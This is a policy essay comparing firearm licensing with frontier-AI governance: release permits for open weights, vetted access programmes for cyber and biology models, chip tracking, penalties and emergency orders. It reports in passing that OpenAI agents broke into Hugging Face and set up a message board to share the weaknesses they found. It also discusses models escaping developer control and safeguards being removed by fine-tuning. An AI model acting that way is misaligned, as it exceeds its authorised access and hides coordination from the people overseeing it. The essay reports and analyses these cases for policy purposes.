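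A release permit also requires different evidence. People soon make many altered versions of a published model, and tests of the original don't reliably show how those versions behave. Toh and Jain would test whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Since enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, most models would eventually fail. It is more useful to ask what the model could do without safeguards, and whether people can already download something equally capable. If they can, refusing a permit would achieve little.

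A developer might obtain a permit by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In research that Casper and colleagues review, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one method needed less than 1% of the compute used for training. But another team applied its own filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people defend computers. An agency could accept filtering as evidence about biological weapons if tests confirmed the result, but it has no comparable way to deal with hacking.

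Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first host the model, watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before deciding whether to publish its weights. A permit could require several months of hosting. This period would show how ordinary customers use the model, but it would reveal little about what someone could do after altering the weights. The developer would therefore still need to test the model without its safeguards.

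Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such restrictions would make the world more dangerous. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator that demands such a guarantee must stop people from using the model directly and allow them only a limited service. The few companies with the full model can then study it, alter it and use it to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, those companies could become more powerful than any state. Criminals and rich organisations would still get the technology by stealing a model or paying to train one.

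Howard would regulate how people use AI by holding them liable for harm and requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories. He argues that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, so wide access would help society find and counter threats. He also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

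That last claim is the weakest part of his case. Staff use models while they are still developing them, and a thief can steal a model that its developer never meant to release. Rules on use are also hard to enforce when the user runs the model on a private machine. Liability works best against people who can be found and have money to lose, so it works better against a hospital than a hacking group. Wide access may still help defenders more than attackers, but Howard supports this mainly with the history of open-source software, which could not carry out attacks by itself.

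Howard's argument about power is stronger, and the events of 2026 support it. Officials decided who could use the newest American models and did not publish their criteria. The Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation of frontier AI, raised much the same fear as Howard had three years earlier. Hosted access does not resolve his concern, because a customer who can query a model still cannot inspect it, or keep it if the provider withdraws it.

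Supporters of restrictions accept many of the benefits of open weights. Toh and Jain mention private use, research that others can repeat, independent audits, less dependence on a few companies, and versions for languages that large developers neglect. Casper and colleagues add that the publication of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues called open-source AI an important public good. In 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor the risks and act if they grew. AISI's later hacking tests provide the kind of evidence NTIA had in mind and strengthen the case for restricting the most capable models.

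Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights off public sites and leave less capable models open. That would preserve most of the benefits they list, but it would not satisfy Howard, whose concern is who controls the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues offer a better basis for compromise. They compare a restriction on publishing frontier models to the embargo that security researchers observe after finding a software flaw, so that the affected companies have time to fix it.

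A publication permit could work the same way. If the agency refused one, it would have to set a date, perhaps six months later, to decide again, and give reasons that a court could review. In the meantime, outside researchers could study the weights at a secure site, and companies and governments could fix the weaknesses the model had exposed. Before each new decision, the agency would check whether a foreign developer had published an equally capable model. If one had, another refusal would deny domestic researchers the weights but would no longer stop anyone from getting equivalent abilities.

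## Deciding who may use a restricted model

A provider that hosts a model can both check the user and limit the activity, because every request passes through its servers. This combined control is the closest working counterpart to a firearm licence with conditions, such as a Canadian target shooter's licence that includes permission to take a rifle to approved ranges. The provider can also block a request that breaks a condition, whereas a firearms officer must rely on the owner to comply.

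Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public can use Fable 5.2, while only vetted users can use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. The company must decide which safeguards to lift and for whom.

### Anthropic's programme for security work

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This invitation-only scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It estimated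 that, for most of these new partners, a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic also takes applications from security workers through a scheme that at first covered only its less capable models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos to the scheme and divided access into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. In the table below, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

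| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

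Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a business registration number and describe their security work. For the upper two tiers, they must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for much of this, but it also asks for evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry.

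Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, much as a Canadian gun business needs a licence that lists its activities. The clients usually receive a finished report and do not use the model themselves.

Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default, and staff review activity that its automated systems flag as suspicious. If a company discovered an attack two months after it happened, the relevant conversation might already have been deleted. Customers already exempt from data retention may keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with even less to review.

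Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Its software also enforces limits on the number of users. If a customer on its developer platform exceeds the limit for its tier, all of that customer's teams lose the special access until the number comes down. Anthropic has said that Glasswing had about 200 members by June, but it has not given figures for the wider programme.

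### OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and admitted people more freely than the developer of Mythos Preview did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two companies in April, when only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was then expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to SecurityBrief.

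The programme has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual filters on requests about hacking. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often each version carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The public version carried out 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

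Removing the filters made almost no difference to how the model answered these requests, because it had been trained to refuse them. OpenAI therefore had to train a second model for its most trusted users, and now has a second set of weights to guard. Anyone who stole those weights would have much less refusal training to remove before misusing them.

Approval depends on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI limits approved customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or pass it to outsiders, and they must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. OpenAI monitors use and can suspend a customer without a refund. Individuals have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key since 1 September.

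Smaller organisations can get help from a firm that has access. In OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the approved partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which may use the models in client work but may not hand over access.

A developer can release a model to unvetted users despite a high danger rating. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was delaying GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. By the end of September, OpenAI had released it broadly, even though it was the company's first model at the "Critical" level (OpenAI, 2026). Vetting then matters only for users who want the safeguards reduced, and preventing misuse by everyone else depends on how well those safeguards work.

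### Access for biology research

Biology programmes are newer and mostly admit institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks each organisation to show that its research fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and public-health work. The organisation must have a way for staff to report misconduct and must name someone to watch for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion.

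These duties make the customer responsible for much of the monitoring. This is sensible because a laboratory knows far better than OpenAI what its staff should be working on, but it also means the scheme works badly for an institution with weak management. OpenAI's separate scheme for less restricted models, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

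Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. In August Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos models. It said it had enrolled the first participants, but not how many. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release through Glasswing, and had used it regularly since. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's computer systems. According to The Next Web, someone working for a contractor appeared to be involved, and Anthropic had found no evidence that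 the breach went further.

Better checks on applicants would not have prevented this, because the intruders had not applied for access. A provider also has to vet the contractors who can access a restricted model, much as a Canadian gun business needs licensed staff. In June, Anthropic made new partners meet security requirements before getting access, and in October it published stricter controls for the upper tiers. It is unclear whether the breach prompted either step. The company does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

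The 2026 reports of illegal resellers and fraudulent accounts concerned hosted models in general and do not show that anyone resold access from a vetted programme.

Vetting a user also does little to predict what the model will do. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees said the agents had set up a message board to share the weaknesses they found. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The company now urges customers in its security programme to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. Even a trustworthy user needs a control like this if the agent can act without asking.

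### A driver's licence for AI users

The companies' programmes cover a few specialised fields, but the proposal for an AI driver's licence, posted on an internet forum, would cover every user of an advanced system. Applicants would prove their identity, study online for five to 12 hours and pass a test on using AI safely and ethically. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the syllabus, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Providers would have to check that each user had a licence.

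The proposal defines advanced systems by the European Union's "high-risk" category, which is a poor fit because it depends largely on what people use a system for, such as hiring or law enforcement. Someone might need a licence to sort job applications with AI but not to ask a general chatbot to write an exploit.

Requiring a licence for every use of a frontier model would have the opposite problem, because most users would have to study for things that were already safe to do. Anthropic described Fable 5 in June as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them each studied for eight hours, they would spend 800 million hours, or about 400,000 years of full-time work.

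A better rule would require a licence only for abilities that providers block by default, such as writing exploits or answering professional questions about dangerous biology. It would need separate classes of licence for different fields, because somebody who is competent to test a bank's network may know nothing about handling viruses. Anthropic's security approval leaves its biology safeguards in place, perhaps for this reason. The proposal prefers a single licence because it is simpler, and cites gun research suggesting that rules on who may own a gun matter more than rules on which guns they may own.

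The exam is the weakest part of the plan because it cannot measure intentions, and a criminal can learn the right answers about ethics. The proposal accepts that background checks are effective for guns, but leaves them out because they would be slow, expensive and unpopular. It keeps the safety course from gun licensing, but the American studies of gun permits offer no support for a licence without an investigation of the applicant.

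An exam could still reduce accidents. Examiners could give candidates an AI agent and a practice network, then ask them to isolate the agent, specify which systems it may touch, and stop it if it goes beyond them. OpenAI recommends similar precautions to its security customers. A practical test would reveal more about a candidate's competence than multiple-choice questions, and examiners could update it as agents changed. The proposed licence would normally be permanent, but passing a test in early 2025 would be weak evidence that someone could manage the agents of late 2026.

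Letting organisations compete to issue licences would also encourage easy exams. According to the proposal, the cheapest and most convenient licences are likely to succeed, and an easy exam makes a licence cheaper and more convenient. Professional bodies could reasonably test skill, since Anthropic already accepts several of their certificates as evidence. A public authority should decide whether the applicant is fit to hold a licence, because it can use criminal records and doesn't lose a fee when it refuses someone.

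The proposal describes a list of everyone with access to advanced AI as a benefit, because investigators could use it. A government could also use the list to find out which journalists or activists used a model, and the list would be much more sensitive if it were linked to what they asked. An AI licensing authority could collect less information by copying Canada's check on sales of ordinary rifles, and confirm a user's licence without learning which model they used or what they typed. The provider would hold the conversations, and investigators would need legal authority to link them to the licence records.

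However little data the authority kept, licensing would exclude some people, including those without accepted identity documents, those who cannot afford the certificates, and self-taught researchers with no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic's rules already have some of these effects. An individual cannot get Red Team Access, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. A public licence could exclude fewer people by accepting a supervised practical test in place of a certificate or an employer's endorsement.

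### Private vetting compared with a public licence

A Canadian whose firearm licence is refused or revoked can challenge the decision before a provincial judge. Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days, which helps if a document was missing but not if the company misjudged the applicant. OpenAI's terms allow it to take any action it considers necessary and provide no independent review. Private companies can usually choose their customers, but this discretion is harder to defend when a security firm needs one of two or three models to do its job.

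When US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access in June, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. People who apply to Anthropic for access to a restricted model could reasonably ask for the same transparency, fairness and clarity.

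The two companies also have different criteria. OpenAI allows approved individuals into Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher could get help with exploits from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. Anthropic has published more detailed requirements than OpenAI, though it warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Reasonable people could weigh those factors differently, which is an argument for having a legislature set the criteria.

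When providers use different criteria, both honest and dishonest applicants get a second chance after a refusal. If each of five providers rejected 90% of malicious applicants, and their mistakes were independent, a malicious applicant who applied to all five would have a 41% chance of at least one approval. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic do not require either company to tell the other about a refusal. With a public licence, every provider would consult the same record.

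Providers should share only withdrawals of access for confirmed misuse, and the person concerned should be able to see the entry and challenge it. Many refusals have nothing to do with misconduct. An applicant may serve the wrong kind of customer or lack proof of its accreditation. If providers copied one another's decisions, one company's error would exclude that applicant everywhere.

Large customers have benefited from the limited releases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got the model before many of their smaller competitors. Anthropic had a good reason to start with widely used software, since fixing one flaw in it protects millions of people. That reason is weaker for a firm that wants the model mainly to improve a product it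 sells. OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its specialised security model, but its biology scheme for institutions is open only to customers with service agreements.

A government can also favour some organisations over others. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the order against Anthropic followed months of conflict with the Pentagon over limits on military use, though officials gave national security as the reason. About 200 firms had access to Mythos before the order. When officials relented in late June, they first restored access for around 100 organisations, all of them American, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait, regardless of their record.

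Private and public vetting are already becoming harder to separate. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, although it moved existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new review. If a European electricity company applies for that tier to test its own grid, American officials therefore help review the application, and no published law sets out how they should decide.

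A public licence could work alongside the companies' own checks. An authority could check the applicant's identity and any record of misuse, while the provider decided which of its models suited the work and monitored how the customer used them. The law could require a deadline for decisions, written reasons for refusals and an independent review. It could also make providers report the number of refusals separately for large and small organisations, so that outsiders could check for favouritism. Canada's police publish the number of gun licences refused and revoked each year.

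Identity checks would not fully solve the problem that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic accepts driving licences as well as passports, and a driving licence usually does not show its holder's nationality. When an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, and the administrator can then add colleagues. A law that restricts access by nationality would have to specify who checks those colleagues.

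### What vetting cannot reach

Vetting depends on a provider to control access, so it does not stop anyone from running an open-weight model on their own machine. Someone whom OpenAI and Anthropic have both refused can download such a model the same day, and so can someone who has lost a public licence for misuse.

Vetting therefore restricts an ability only until an open-weight model has it too. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Defenders can use the time before then, but Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 flaws, which is a benefit only to the extent that somebody fixes them before attackers can find them.

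Admitting more defenders early would speed up repairs but increase the chance of a leak. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the strongest security tools, roughly a thousand times as many as Glasswing had in June. Once people can download an equally capable model, a licensing authority should relax its requirements for that ability, because the checks would then mainly delay people who obey them.

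## Enforcing the scheme and its legal limits

Officials need a way to detect developers that train models without applying for the required licences and permits. The most promising way is to track AI chips, because a chip, like a gun and unlike a file of weights, has a serial number and is in one place at a time.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that large clusters of chips are hard to hide and that officials can measure their capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so records could start with very few manufacturers, much as ATF starts a gun trace with the maker.

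### What chip records show about an unlicensed training run

A chip register would link each serial number to an owner and an approved data centre, which makes it more like a register of gunmakers' machine tools than a register of guns. If each chip performs 5×10^14 useful operations per second, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 23,000 chips for 100 days. If the register shows that many chips at a site whose owner has no licence, inspectors know which site to visit. They still don't know whether anyone is breaking the law, because the same chips could be running an existing model for customers.

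The records also have to be accurate. In a country with a million registered chips, errors in 2.3% of the entries could hide enough chips for this run. Smuggling is one cause of such errors. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

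A location check can test whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known site sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or a dishonest operator can also cause a delay.

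Nvidia already has software that does this, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November the company announced that newer AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines reply times with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the chips Nvidia has sold.

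Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell central Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is less than 20 miles away.

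A know-your-customer duty on data centres would cover the many developers who rent chips instead of owning them. A cloud company bills its customers, so it knows how many chips each one used and for how long. If it also had to verify their identities, it could tell an authority when an unlicensed customer had booked enough capacity for a frontier model.

| Check | What it could show | What it would miss |
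|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Which owners have enough chips for a large run | What the chips are doing; chips resold without a record |
| Location check | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Who is using the chip remotely; chips that are switched off or disconnected |
| Customer check by a data centre | Who is renting the chips, how many and for how long | Front companies; runs split between providers; developers with their own data centres |

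All three checks work best on a single large run. Fine-tuning a model with 10^22 operations would take ten of these chips about 23 days, which would look like ordinary commercial use. Training a model with 3×10^25 operations would take nearly 7,000 chips 100 days. The data centre's operator would notice that run, but it would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold and might need no licence.

A developer could also split a large training run among several providers. Training at several sites at once is slow because the chips have to keep exchanging updates, but the developer could use the providers one after another. It could rent 23,000 chips from one company for 20 days, save the weights, and continue with a second company. After five companies, the run would total 10^26 operations, and each company would have supplied only a fifth of them. Detecting this would require every provider to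 report its large customers to one authority, which would add up the totals and count affiliated companies together.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to run the check before training starts. The developer would notify its government or an international body, and the cloud company would verify the notification before providing the chips. The cloud company's role would be somewhat like that of an American gun dealer, who has to request a background check before handing over a gun. The board concedes that a developer could rent chips in a country outside the system.

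Chip records are least useful against someone running copied weights. Ten data-centre chips can hold even a 1.4-terabyte model, while training a frontier model in 100 days takes more than 20,000. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would start at 10^17 operations per second, or about 200 of these chips. A threshold low enough to catch ten chips would also cover many universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors would still have to find out which model each was running.

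Better hardware may eventually help. The board describes sealed meters that would measure a site's power use and the traffic between its chips. These could reveal a large training run, though not what the model was learning. Chips that could prove what they had computed would reveal more, but experts disagree about whether governments could rely on them to check one another. The most optimistic think this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

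### Chip tracking in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The department could choose inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength, and company statements are weak because a smuggler willing to falsify a customs form would also sign a false statement.

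The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November makes Foster's account easier to believe.

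Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to two details in the version that a House committee passed in March. Audits need only be "periodic", so a company with enough warning could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrived. The department would also have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, suggests unannounced inspections like those at nuclear sites. This change is sensible, and the department could probably make it without a new law, since periodic audits can be unannounced.

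Congress was close to passing the bill in early December. In July lawmakers had moved to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this move a new escalation in the technology rivalry. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last that the measures needed to join the package, which Congress still had to vote on.

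Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

Even if all three pass, they will do little for a domestic licensing scheme. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so it would not require a company that trained an unlicensed model in Texas on chips bought in California to report where the chips were. A legislature that wanted chip records to support developer licences would have to extend the reporting requirement to domestic data centres.

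### Penalties and emergency orders

Penalties need to be large enough to matter to a very rich company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that never registers faces a penalty of $10,000 a day. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from Rep. Trahan's office, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for a top-tier developer that denies its verifier access. Breaking an emergency order costs up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful breach is also a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

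A company that only just qualified for the top tier would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the highest daily fine would be more than twice its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $100 million a day, the same fine would be a tenth of its daily revenue, and its managers might decide to pay it. The threat of prison matters more at such a company, because the managers would have to serve the sentence themselves.

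The emergency order is the bill's closest equivalent to suspending a gun licence. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

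A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington.

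A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up with closed ones on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. The orders could therefore allow enough time to repair safeguards or warn likely victims, but a similar model might be free to download soon after they ended.

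In September, Senate negotiators were considering a broader power. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Such a power is closer to a permit than to an emergency suspension, because the government could use it before the model had caused any problems.

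Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give officials much less power. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

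Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and has suggested that future proposals will address some of the other complaints.

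| Power | Who acts first | Test | How the holder can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's licence suspension | A chief firearms officer | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the holder is no longer eligible | No appeal to a provincial judge under section 74 |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model | A hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | The government | A model judged unsafe | Federal court |
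| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk from a model, with a listed cause | Contest the request before any order |

In June, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a hearing, so the company had reason to want a judge involved. Going to court first works better when the model is already on the developer's servers, because a court can order it off next week almost as effectively as today, unless an attack is under way. If the developer is about to publish the weights, a delay of one day could make the case pointless. A legislature could let an official halt publication for a few days while the court decides, and require a judge's approval for a longer halt.

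A Canadian firearms officer suspends a person's licence, which bars them from using any of their guns. The proposed American FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary restrict a model. It has no developer licence to suspend, so a developer with careless security could go on training its next model. A scheme with both powers could stop a dangerous model from a responsible developer, or stop an irresponsible developer before its next model became dangerous.

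Neither power recovers weights that have left the developer. The FRONTIER Act's orders would apply to what a frontier developer does with its model. If the developer had published the weights a month earlier, the Secretary could make it close its download page and its hosted service. A criminal group that already had the file would be unaffected, and a hospital that had downloaded it lawfully might be too. Suspending a gunmaker's licence has the same limit, because it stops new sales but doesn't disable the guns already sold.

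An order could be more effective if it also applied to others who hold the model's weights. When a developer has shared weights with a few partners, the register lists the partners who could be ordered to stop using them. For published weights, the order could require cloud companies and download sites to refuse files that match the register's hashes, though altered copies would no longer match.

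A bill proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make companies build a "kill switch" into certain frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The kill switch requirement would help most with models that escape control inside a data centre, because a new holder of a model's weights file could remove any switch built into it.

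### Border rules for weights and chips

Governments already license the export of many technologies, so they have a way to control model weights without a new AI law. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that an export under American rules can include posting non-public data on the internet or showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. But the rules generally do not apply to software published without restrictions on sharing.

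The Commerce Department first tried to control model weights themselves in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for trusted companies and countries. The department also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies produced on American chips. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

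The next major rule dealt with Nvidia chips that Chinese developers had been renting in other countries' data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Martin reports that the rule matters particularly to businesses in Malaysia and Singapore. To comply, a data centre has to know who is behind each customer account, so the rule works partly as a know-your-customer duty.

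China proposed its own controls on 16 October. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would cover overseas deployment of restricted models. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Until China adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

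| Rule | What it controls | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weights rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Exports of the largest closed models' weights | Not controlled as such | Exempt |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (lifted) | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Barred for foreign nationals | Not at issue, because Anthropic had published neither model |
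| US remote-use rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Not the rule's target | Unaffected; anyone can still download them |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Exports of 23 AI technologies | Exempt | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for open-source exports |

Exempting weights that are already public makes sense, because licensing cannot undo their release. But the 2025 American rule also exempted the act of publishing. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but could have posted them publicly without one, so the rule could have encouraged the riskier choice. China's draft appears to treat new open-source releases separately from technology that is already public, which would allow officials to review new releases before publication.

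Since 2020, American export law has kept files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame under export control, even after someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for the weights of the most capable models. Whether that rule would survive a court challenge depends partly on whether weights count as speech.

### Whether the US Constitution protects weights

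The First Amendment protects some computer code because programmers use code to explain ideas. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, but probably not the models' weights. People write algorithms as text, teach them in university courses and discuss them line by line, while a model's weights may be a list of trillions of numbers that one computer produced for another to read.

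The encryption cases of the 1990s are the main precedents. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules for weapons required him to get a licence first. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that his code was speech, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. Mark and Scher read the appeals court as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and they compare weights to it. But Bernstein's case was about source code, the form that people write, and the decision never became binding precedent.

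Two later rulings are more useful to a regulator. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but allowed the government to restrict what it did. A permit requirement for publishing model weights could rest on the same reasoning, even if a judge found the weights partly expressive.

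The case against protecting weights could also weaken. Mark and Scher rely on people understanding very little of what goes on inside a model. Researchers are trying to change that, and they publish weights partly so that others can check their results. A university laboratory that released a small model with a paper explaining how it works internally would have a better claim to protection than a company selling a chatbot.

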